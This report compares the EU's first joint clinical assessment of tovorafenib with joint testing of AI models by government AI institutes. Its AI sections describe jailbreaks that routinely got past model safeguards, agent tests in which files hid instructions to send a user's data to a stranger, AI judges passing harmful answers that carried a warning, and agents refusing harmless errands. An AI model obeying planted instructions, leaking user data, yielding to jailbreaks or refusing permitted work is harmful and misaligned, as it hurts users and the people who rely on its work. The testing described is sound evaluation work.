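For PICO 5, the company compared patients with the V600E mutation in FIREFLY-1 with 36 patients who had taken dabrafenib and trametinib in a study that Bouffet and colleagues published in 2023. An ordinary indirect comparison requires a treatment common to both studies, and these had none, so the company used an unanchored matching-adjusted indirect comparison. This method gives each tovorafenib patient a weight, $w_i$, so that the weighted group resembles the other study's patients on average. For the analysis of progression, the company matched age, sex, earlier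 surgery, earlier radiotherapy and how well patients could manage daily life.

Uneven weights make the result less precise, because a few patients then dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The analysis of progression included 12 tovorafenib patients, but after weighting the effective sample size was 5.81. The result would be about the same if three patients each counted seven times as much as each of the other nine. The weights would then sum to 30 and their squares to 156, giving an effective sample size of $900/156 \approx 5.8$. The actual weights may have been spread differently.

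That figure applies only to progression. The other outcomes had slightly more data.

| Outcome | Tovorafenib (unweighted) | Dabrafenib with trametinib | Weighted comparison (95% confidence interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour response, judged by the study doctors | 4 of 10 | 19 of 36 | Odds ratio 0.56 (0.08 to 3.84) | 6.64 |
| Tumour response, judged by independent reviewers | 5 of 10 | 7 of 36 | Odds ratio 7.26 (0.98 to 53.68) | 6.64 |
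| Time to progression or death | Median 13.7 months | Median 36.9 months | Hazard ratio 4.88 (2.14 to 11.14) | 5.81 |
| Severe adverse events | 20 of 22 | 22 of 36 | Odds ratio 12.65 (2.30 to 69.58) | 14.26 |
| Stopped treatment because of adverse events | 3 of 22 | 8 of 36 | Odds ratio 0.58 (0.11 to 3.03) | 14.26 |

Tumour response looks worse on tovorafenib when the study doctors judge the scans but much better when independent reviewers do. Most of the difference comes from the older study, where the doctors saw a response in 53% of patients and the reviewers saw one in only 19%. The assessors could not explain this gap. Both groups also used criteria that were developed for fast-growing gliomas and suit these tumours poorly.

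The result on progression looks clearer. Eleven of the 12 tovorafenib patients got worse or died, compared with nine of 36 on the other treatment, and a hazard ratio of 4.88 would mean almost five times the rate. However, the assessors warned that readers should not necessarily interpret any of these estimates as causal. The company had not adjusted for tumour type, tumour site or earlier chemotherapy. Patients in FIREFLY-1 had typically received three earlier drug treatments, while a few in the other study had received none, which could make tovorafenib look worse than it is. The other study also included a few patients with fast-growing gliomas, which could make tovorafenib look better. The assessors did not guess at the direction of the overall bias, and they were probably right not to.

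The assessors also found that the company had left nine eligible patients out of the analysis of tumour response without an adequate reason. They did not report the company's check for hidden differences between the studies because it contained several errors. There was no usable comparison for survival or quality of life.

A conference abstract, *From Eight PICOs to One*, describes the single answer as based on tumour response. The report also compares progression and adverse events, but the abstract is right that the report could answer only a very small part of the scope, and that the answer was weak.

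### Germany starts too early

When the Coordination Group endorsed the report, the German co-assessors expected to use it in Germany. Beate Wieseler, who heads IQWiG's drug assessment department, said the work had shown "that the new EU HTA process works", and IQWiG (2026) announced that the report would feed into the German benefit assessment. Eleven days later, on 15 May, the German assessment of tovorafenib began without the report.

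The reason was a German ordinance that barred the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) from considering a joint report that was still unpublished when the national procedure started, as G-BA's *Nutzenbewertung für Orphan Drugs* (2026) explains. At that point, the Commission's procedural check had four days left, and publication took another three weeks. Germany had access to the report's contents because IQWiG had helped write it.

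A joint report could easily come too late for Germany again. For tovorafenib, the EU deadlines for endorsing and checking the report would have run out in early June. The group took only ten of its 30 days, and the report was still too late. A German benefit assessment normally starts when the drug goes on sale. If a company launches there within about six weeks of the licence, the assessment can therefore start before the joint report is out, even when the report is on time. Germany could solve this by letting its assessors use a report that appears while they are still working.

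### What the German reviewers did instead

Tovorafenib has orphan status, and German law treats an orphan medicine's licence as proof of added benefit until the medicine's sales pass €30 million in a year. Until then, the G-BA decides only how large the benefit is. It judges this from the trials behind the licence, without first choosing a comparator, and normally does the clinical review itself. IQWiG, the German body that knew the evidence best, therefore had a small role. Its *Tovorafenib (malignes Gliom)* (2026) estimated only the number of patients and the cost of treating them.

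The G-BA's reviewers reviewed FIREFLY-1 again, including its design, outcomes and statistics. Some of this repeated the Irish and German assessors' work, but the two reviews differed in four important ways.

- **Data.** The company's European dossier used results up to May 2024. Its German dossier added results up to June 2025, and the G-BA used these because they followed patients for longer.
- **Patients.** The joint comparison included at most 22 patients, all with the V600E mutation. The G-BA looked at adverse events in all 137 patients in the two relevant arms of the trial.
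- **Outcomes.** Member states had asked for tumour response and time to progression. The G-BA did not count either in its assessment, because it was unclear whether they mattered to patients in themselves.
- **Method.** The joint report presented the indirect comparison with warnings. The G-BA rejected it, partly because it considers this type of analysis unsuitable in principle when one of the studies provides only aggregate data.

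The reviewers also found that the company's German dossier reported three deaths under survival and five under safety, whereas the trial's own report recorded nine. The dossier's two counts differed because they covered different groups of patients, but the reviewers could not work out why it did not report all nine deaths under survival.

The assessors set aside the quality-of-life results because too few patients had returned the questionnaires, and the eyesight results because the company had not described the tests well enough. That left deaths and adverse events in a trial without a control group. They concluded that these data could not show whether tovorafenib affects survival. Severe adverse events had affected 82.5% of patients, but the assessors could not reach a final judgement on the drug's safety.

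The G-BA did use one product of the joint work, the company's European dossier, alongside the German one. The German dossier referred back to analyses in the European dossier, which presumably saved the company some writing. On the ladder of reliance, Germany accepted the shared data but not, at this stage, the shared evidence report.

### What weight the joint report had in Germany

In November 2026 the G-BA announced in *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* that it had included a joint clinical assessment in a national procedure for the first time. The medicine was again tovorafenib. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelbewertung* (2026), the committee could not quantify the added benefit.

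This is compatible with the earlier exclusion, because Germany separates assessment from appraisal. The reviewers, whose assessment was published on 17 August, could not take the joint report into account. The committee decided almost three months later, after a public consultation and a hearing, when the joint report had been public for five months. The report therefore entered the German procedure at the appraisal stage, after Germany had finished its own assessment, which is the reverse of the order the EU system was designed for.

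The joint report probably had little influence on the result. Under the orphan rule, the committee had to accept that tovorafenib had some added benefit, so it only had to decide how much. The report's only estimates came with a warning against reading them as causal, and the G-BA's reviewers had already rejected the same comparison. The committee's finding of an unquantifiable benefit is also what one would expect from the single-arm trial alone.

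The drug had been available in Germany since May, with the statutory health insurers paying for it, so the decision did not determine whether patients there could get it. The finding on added benefit matters mainly for the price negotiations that follow.

### France reaches two conclusions from the same evidence

France first considered tovorafenib for its early access scheme, which lets patients get a promising drug before the ordinary decision on reimbursement. Ipsen had also applied for ordinary reimbursement. For early access, the expert committee on medicines at the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the French HTA body, gives an opinion, and then the HAS board decides.

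On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the joint report came out, the committee advised against early access. On 2 July the board granted it for twelve months. HAS's *Décision n° 2026.0117/DC/SEM* (2026) sets out both positions, which hardly differ on the evidence. The committee called the FIREFLY-1 data weak and set aside the company's indirect comparisons because of their methods. The board also accepted that the only trial so far had no control group.

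The committee and the board disagreed about what should follow. The law requires that no appropriate treatment exists. The committee considered chemotherapy and trametinib appropriate because French doctors use and recommend them, though neither is licensed for this purpose. The board replied that unlicensed treatments with weak evidence are not appropriate. The committee saw no sign that the drug would substantially change patients' care and worried about slowed growth in children near puberty. The board gave more weight to the needs of children who had relapsed and to a randomised trial with results expected in 2028.

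This is a good example of a shared assessment with separate appraisals, except that both appraisals came from one agency. More precise evidence might have brought the two appraisals closer together, but a joint report could not have settled whether an unlicensed drug counts as an appropriate treatment.

The joint report would have been of limited help to France for another reason. Its only comparison was with dabrafenib plus trametinib, but among patients with the V600E mutation, Ipsen requested early access only for those who had already taken that combination or could not take it. For the patients France was considering, the relevant alternatives were chemotherapy and trametinib alone, and the report could not answer the questions about either. The board did not list the joint report among the documents behind its decision, though the experts may have read it.

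By August, three groups of experts had looked at indirect comparisons for tovorafenib. The joint assessors reported one with strong warnings, the French committee set the company's comparisons aside, and the German reviewers rejected the one in the European dossier. The three groups agreed more closely than these different outcomes suggest. Experts in at least two countries therefore spent time identifying weaknesses that they should have been able to look up in a joint report.

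### Croatia translates the summary

In Croatia, Hrvatski zavod za javno zdravstvo published the report's full official summary in Croatian, with its tables and warnings, but did not add a national assessment or a conclusion on whether the drug is worth paying for.

A small agency could save much work this way, as some did by translating reports from the earlier voluntary network. But translating a report does not show that anyone used it in a decision.

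The contrast with Germany is consistent with the idea that joint reports save the most work where national requirements are lightest. But two countries are too few to establish this, and the German rule on orphan drugs makes Germany a special case.

### Duplication or an early case

According to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments*, the Commission describes joint assessments as a way for countries to review medicines together "rather than carrying out separate national assessments". By that standard, the first one did badly, because the country that had helped write the report carried out its own clinical review of the same trial. Pharmaceutical Technology found the practical benefits for Ipsen difficult to discern, which seems fair because the company had to prepare a European dossier for eight PICOs, seven of which produced no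 comparative result, and then a German dossier with newer data.

Supporters can reply that this was a hard first case. Lumanity, a consultancy, notes that orphan medicines commonly raise such problems of evidence and method. The assessors from two countries learned to work together and endorsed the report quickly. The European Patients' Forum's *Patient organisations' joint statement on the first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) report*, which 15 organisations signed, welcomed the efforts to involve patients and carers. A carer had commented in writing on the scope and the draft, and national agencies might not have found one so easily for a disease this rare.

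*The Template, Not the Exception* (2026), an essay by critics of the system, rejects this defence. It describes the joint assessment as an audit of the company's evidence against fixed methodological guidance, and argues that its design made the outcome foreseeable, whichever drug was assessed.

The critics are partly right. The joint assessment clashed with the German timetable because of the two sets of deadlines. Results without a comparator were excluded because of the regulation, but the German review of orphan medicines depends heavily on such results. Both problems can recur with any orphan medicine that has only a single-arm trial, and all new orphan medicines join the system in January 2028. The randomised trial of tovorafenib now under way will not fully solve the problem for that drug either, because it compares it with chemotherapy in patients who need their first drug treatment,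 whereas every PICO in the joint assessment concerned patients who had already had one.

But the essay's argument is much weaker for drugs with good trials. If a company has tested its drug against a treatment that many states use, the same rules should produce a direct comparison they can all rely on. The German orphan rule would not apply to most such drugs, so IQWiG could often do the national assessment itself and, if the timing allowed, draw on a joint report. A single assessment of a medicine for a rare disease cannot show whether that will happen.

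The other assessments will better test whether national authorities rely on the joint reports. A report on small-cell lung cancer followed in July, and the sixth report was out by December. Lung cancer trials can usually recruit enough patients for a control group, so a national authority that still repeats the clinical review for such a drug will have less justification than Germany had with tovorafenib.

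## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Government AI institutes began testing models together in October 2024, a few months before EU states began joint clinical assessments. No law requires the institutes to cooperate, and no authority has to take their results into account. But in some of the exercises, two or three governments gave the same model the same test and compared their scores, which provides a kind of evidence the medicines system lacks.

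### The network and its exercises

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, members met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network now focuses on measuring what advanced models can do. The UK is its coordinator for 2026.

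The network has no legal powers, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or make one member accept another's results. It has run three joint testing exercises, mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two members later ran another exercise together.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a multilingual benchmark in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; only the US ran the multilingual one |
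| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 699 prompts on safeguards, in up to ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Third, July 2025 | Two models for leakage and fraud, two others for hacking | 156 leakage and fraud tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore for leakage and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Three unnamed models | 12 workplace and personal scenarios | Both, separately |

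### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the three institutes were more interested in how to test jointly than in the model, so it did not matter that the benchmarks were easy. For the mathematics problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The US institute measured 96.4% correct answers and the UK institute 94.8%, but the Singapore institute measured only 89.9%.

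Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the differences to two details of the test software that could not have been discovered from the scores alone: how it picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text it allowed. After the institutes had compared code and transcripts, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8% (a score of 96.2%), so the software had caused more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes.

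The reading test produced a different kind of gap, because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the answers on a scale that rewards both accuracy and completeness. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time refining its instructions, and got 82.7. Debugging cannot close this gap, because each institute measured something slightly different. Choosing a prompt is much like choosing the comparator in a drug assessment, and another authority can learn little from a score unless it knows which prompt the testers used.

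On the multilingual benchmark, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US team had written its reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they should involve native speakers, and they did so in the second exercise.

### Ten languages and several legal systems

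All nine members other than the US took part in the second exercise. Singapore led it, with Japan and the UK as co-leaders in the version that the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members divided the work. They translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran all the tests and sent the responses to the other institutes, whose annotators each judged responses in one to three languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, on slightly different computing set-ups.

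The prompts tested whether a model would help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and whether it would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

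An AI model also graded every response, but less reliably. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreements most often occurred when the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the AI judge rated the response acceptable because of the warning.

Human grades do not necessarily apply in other jurisdictions either. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after the poet's death. In the EU, where protection lasts 70 years, the same response could be unacceptable. Both jurisdictions can use the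 model's response as evidence, but the label "acceptable" already includes some appraisal.

### Agents that leak data and solve hacking puzzles

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, this time testing agents in two strands. The network published the results alongside its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

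Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary errands with a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless errand or could not complete it. In the English tests, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

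Grading was harder than in the second exercise. One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test, much as the EU fixes the scope of a medicine's assessment before it starts.

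The UK led the hacking strand, which used 40 professional-level puzzles (a benchmark called Cybench) and 79 generally easier ones. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The US did not take part, but the others used its centre's version of Cybench.

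Most of the settings mattered less than the first exercise might suggest:

- Extra instructions in the prompt and the removal of a single software tool had no significant effect on success.
- More randomness in the output reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.
- One model used up its text budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, yet doubling the budget barely helped.
- Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

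The choice of benchmark mattered most. Chance also played a large part, since one model had mixed results across repeated attempts on 57% of the easier puzzles, and the other did on 49%. An institute that tests a model once on each puzzle could therefore report a different list of solved puzzles from one that tests it ten times, even with the same model and software. The three institutes divided up the settings and pooled their results, so the exercise is better evidence on the effect of settings than on differences between institutes.

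### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

Singapore and South Korea tested those differences more directly. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) presented their exercise in January, and a full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. Each institute wrote six scenarios in which an agent had to do routine work, such as processing a refund or booking a flight, without revealing data to the wrong people. Both then ran all 12 scenarios ten times on each model, each with software it had built independently. They used the same grading criteria and the same AI model as judge.

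The strictest measure was the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the results are hard to reproduce on independently built software, but the results in the table look somewhat more reproducible than that. In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and both institutes rank the models in the same order within each set of scenarios.

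The exception is large, however, and comes from correctness alone. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B did the whole task correctly in 58.3% of Singapore's runs, the highest rate of the three models, but in only 35.0% of South Korea's, the lowest. Its safety hardly changed, with every safety criterion met in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of South Korea's. An authority would have got the same answer from both institutes about which model handles data most safely, but different answers about which does the work best.

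The institutes cannot tell from this exercise what caused the exception, because their two set-ups differed in several ways. In South Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between agent and user. The limits on the length of a run also differed, and Singapore's percentages leave out 17 runs that hit the limit. The institutes kept such differences on purpose, to see whether the findings would hold despite them. In the first exercise, they could trace the cause of the mathematics gap because they had worked through each other's code and output.

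Safety scores should also be reported with a count of the risks that an agent never faced. When both countries ran South Korea's scenarios, Model C failed to reach the relevant step for 19.1% of the safety criteria in South Korea's runs and 2.5% in Singapore's. An agent that gets stuck before writing an email cannot leak anything in it, so the institutes excluded the criteria an agent never reached from the safety score and reported their share separately.

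### The UK–US tests of unreleased models

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI and US AISI), as they were then called, came closest to a report by two assessors in late 2024, when they tested two models before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes worked together on methods and interpretation and published a single technical report on the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but each ran its own tests and reported its own findings.

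NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results. The figures in brackets are for the best of the other models the institutes tested for comparison.

| Area | US findings | UK findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts on research questions, but at times above them when it had software tools | Not published |
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of tasks at "apprentice" level, from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private (29%) |
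| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% for improving other AI models (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

On hacking, the model was slightly behind its best rival in the US tests and slightly ahead in the UK tests. The US difference was one challenge out of 40, so the two findings do not really conflict.

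The contrast was sharper for the second model, OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. The institutes tested the same areas as before, except safeguards, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a hacking task as solved if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts. In the US tests, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model. In the UK tests, it equalled the best other model at apprentice level, with 46%, and did worse on the easier tasks, with 79% against 90%. A government could conclude from the US findings alone that o1 was an advance in hacking, but would probably conclude from the UK findings alone that it was not. The report's summary of the hacking tests lists both findings without a common conclusion.

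In an EU joint clinical assessment, the assessor and co-assessor would have had to agree on one text or record a scientific disagreement. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls the work on Claude "parallel" testing and puts "joint" in inverted commas, which seems fair. The arrangement let two institutes with different tasks cover more ground in a short time, and it let the UK use private challenges that the developer was less likely to have trained on. But neither institute fully repeated the other's tests.

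In both reports, the two institutes warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The EU regulation similarly bars joint reports from judging a medicine's overall added value, but no law required the institutes to set this limit. NIST also notes that views on which requests are harmful differ between the two countries.

Timing would limit the use of such reports elsewhere. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October but published the report only on 19 November, so a third government that wanted to act on the release date would have had no published findings to use. For o1, the institutes tested an early version without all of the final safeguards. That version also had trouble using tools, so the institutes had to adapt their software to it, and they made no claims about other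 versions.

The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, titled *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test measured how often models could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. UK AISI reports a single finding on behalf of both institutes, that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed US models in hacking. This is closer to a real joint report than the 2024 tests were.

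Joint tests of unreleased American models may become harder. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The network cannot apply the kind of pressure that a medicine company faces if it fails to supply a joint dossier, when it receives separate requests from national authorities that can refuse to pay for its drug.

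### What members agreed in San Diego

The December 2025 meeting produced eight points of consensus, which the network published in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before they develop or run it
- explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly
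- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- describe each test separately, including the elicitation
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these eight principles. However, the principles let the evaluator choose the purpose of a test, whereas the EU collects questions from every member state. An institute could therefore follow all eight without answering anyone else's questions.

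Members left five questions open: whether a test needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what to prioritise, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than only the model inside it.

By the time members met again in Seoul in July 2026, some had published papers on three of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that would help attackers or let developers train on the test. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. The papers did not cover the other two questions, risk models and report templates. Of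 the five, the template probably matters most for reuse, because an authority needs to find the same information in the same place in every report.

### The first common guidance

The network's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out at the same time as the Seoul meeting. It is meant for outside evaluators, such as specialist firms, and covers existing tests that software can grade automatically. It excludes safeguard tests, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. Much of the members' own joint testing therefore falls outside its scope, including all the work on agents. The network plans to address agents next.

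The guidance covers problems that the exercises exposed. Scoring should be the same for every model, but the way evaluators obtain answers may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The three institutes' different prompts in the 2024 reading test could all be legitimate under this rule, provided each institute stated its aim. Singapore's low mathematics score in 2024 shows the need for detailed records. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the AI judge, and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings.

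Another rule is meant to stop evaluators from tuning a test until it gives a flattering result. They should adjust prompts using one part of the questions and calculate the final score on the rest. The guidance gives 70–80% as a rule of thumb for the first part, which would leave only 8 to 12 questions for the score on a benchmark of 40.

The advice on faulty copies of a model is more debatable. A provider may run a model in a way that weakens it, so evaluators should check that early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible for catching technical faults, but it could also lead evaluators to look harder for errors when their results differ from the developer's than when they agree, which would make the test less independent.

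### The network's place on the ladder of reliance

The network's members have long been on the first step of the ladder, since they share findings, code and sometimes transcripts. On the second step, authorities use the same methods but each still runs and interprets its own tests. The network has only partly reached this step, because its common guidance covers one type of test and is not binding.

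They have also tried the third step, where one authority accepts another's test data. In the second exercise and the leakage strand of the third, most institutes judged responses that Singapore had generated, without running the model themselves. This worked, but it was research into methods, and no decision on a model's release depended on it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 went further in one way, because two governments endorsed the same finding. But both had taken part in the work, so the assessment does not show that a third government would accept the finding without testing the model itself.

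## What governments use AI evaluations for

A joint clinical assessment is useful because each national health system must decide whether to pay for a drug. Most governments that test AI models have no such decision to make, because developers can release models in those countries without asking for permission. A test result has legal consequences only if a law specifies them.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such laws in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU but not the US or China. Only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every public evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. Prohibitions target what people do with an AI system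 nearly four times as often as what the system can do. If a law bans only the use of AI to build a weapon, a test showing that a model could help build one has no legal effect until someone tries to use it that way.

### The European Union: evaluation as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives evaluations the clearest legal role. It regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

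$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the AI institutes' first joint exercise, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's, $10^{26}$. One jurisdiction may therefore require an evaluation of a model that the other's law does not cover.

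The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify who must run the tests, and its preamble allows both internal and independent external testing.

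The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories report each model's risks and evaluation results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless they can show that it is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process, or they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise, keep information secure and promise confidentiality, but they do not have to be based in the EU.

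Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, although models that were on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Its powers build on each other:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
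3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The third power is the nearest equivalent to a national appraisal of a medicine. One part of it lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but the Act allows this only if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A report from the UK or Singapore could prompt the AI Office to start such an evaluation, but could not replace it. The AI Office could get around this limit by appointing the foreign testers as its experts.

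The Commission may also be reluctant to use its powers against American companies. Schwab and colleagues discuss analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. They also cite a dispute over how far the EU's rules will spread. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documentation only in Europe. The other points out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so users elsewhere benefit too. The two arguments are compatible, because other countries might get the safer model without their governments seeing the evaluation.

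### The United States: voluntary access before release

In the US, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told federal agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

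- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners
- choose these partners together with the government

This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. On paper, the evaluation determines only whether a model is covered, which affects who gets early access. It concerns only hacking, so a government worried about biological weapons would learn nothing about that risk from it. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments or evaluations done outside the federal government. Even if the NSA told an ally its conclusion, the ally could not judge it without knowing the classified method.

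The order also leaves out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although it requires the agencies to consult the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute. CAISI mainly runs unclassified tests under voluntary agreements, and the developer is often the one who acts on the results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The Commerce Department has also given CAISI the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This could make it awkward for the centre to give a foreign regulator evidence that the regulator might use to restrict an American model.

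According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Other governments therefore cannot tell what evidence it requires.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different legal instrument to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

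The department did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global,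 2026).

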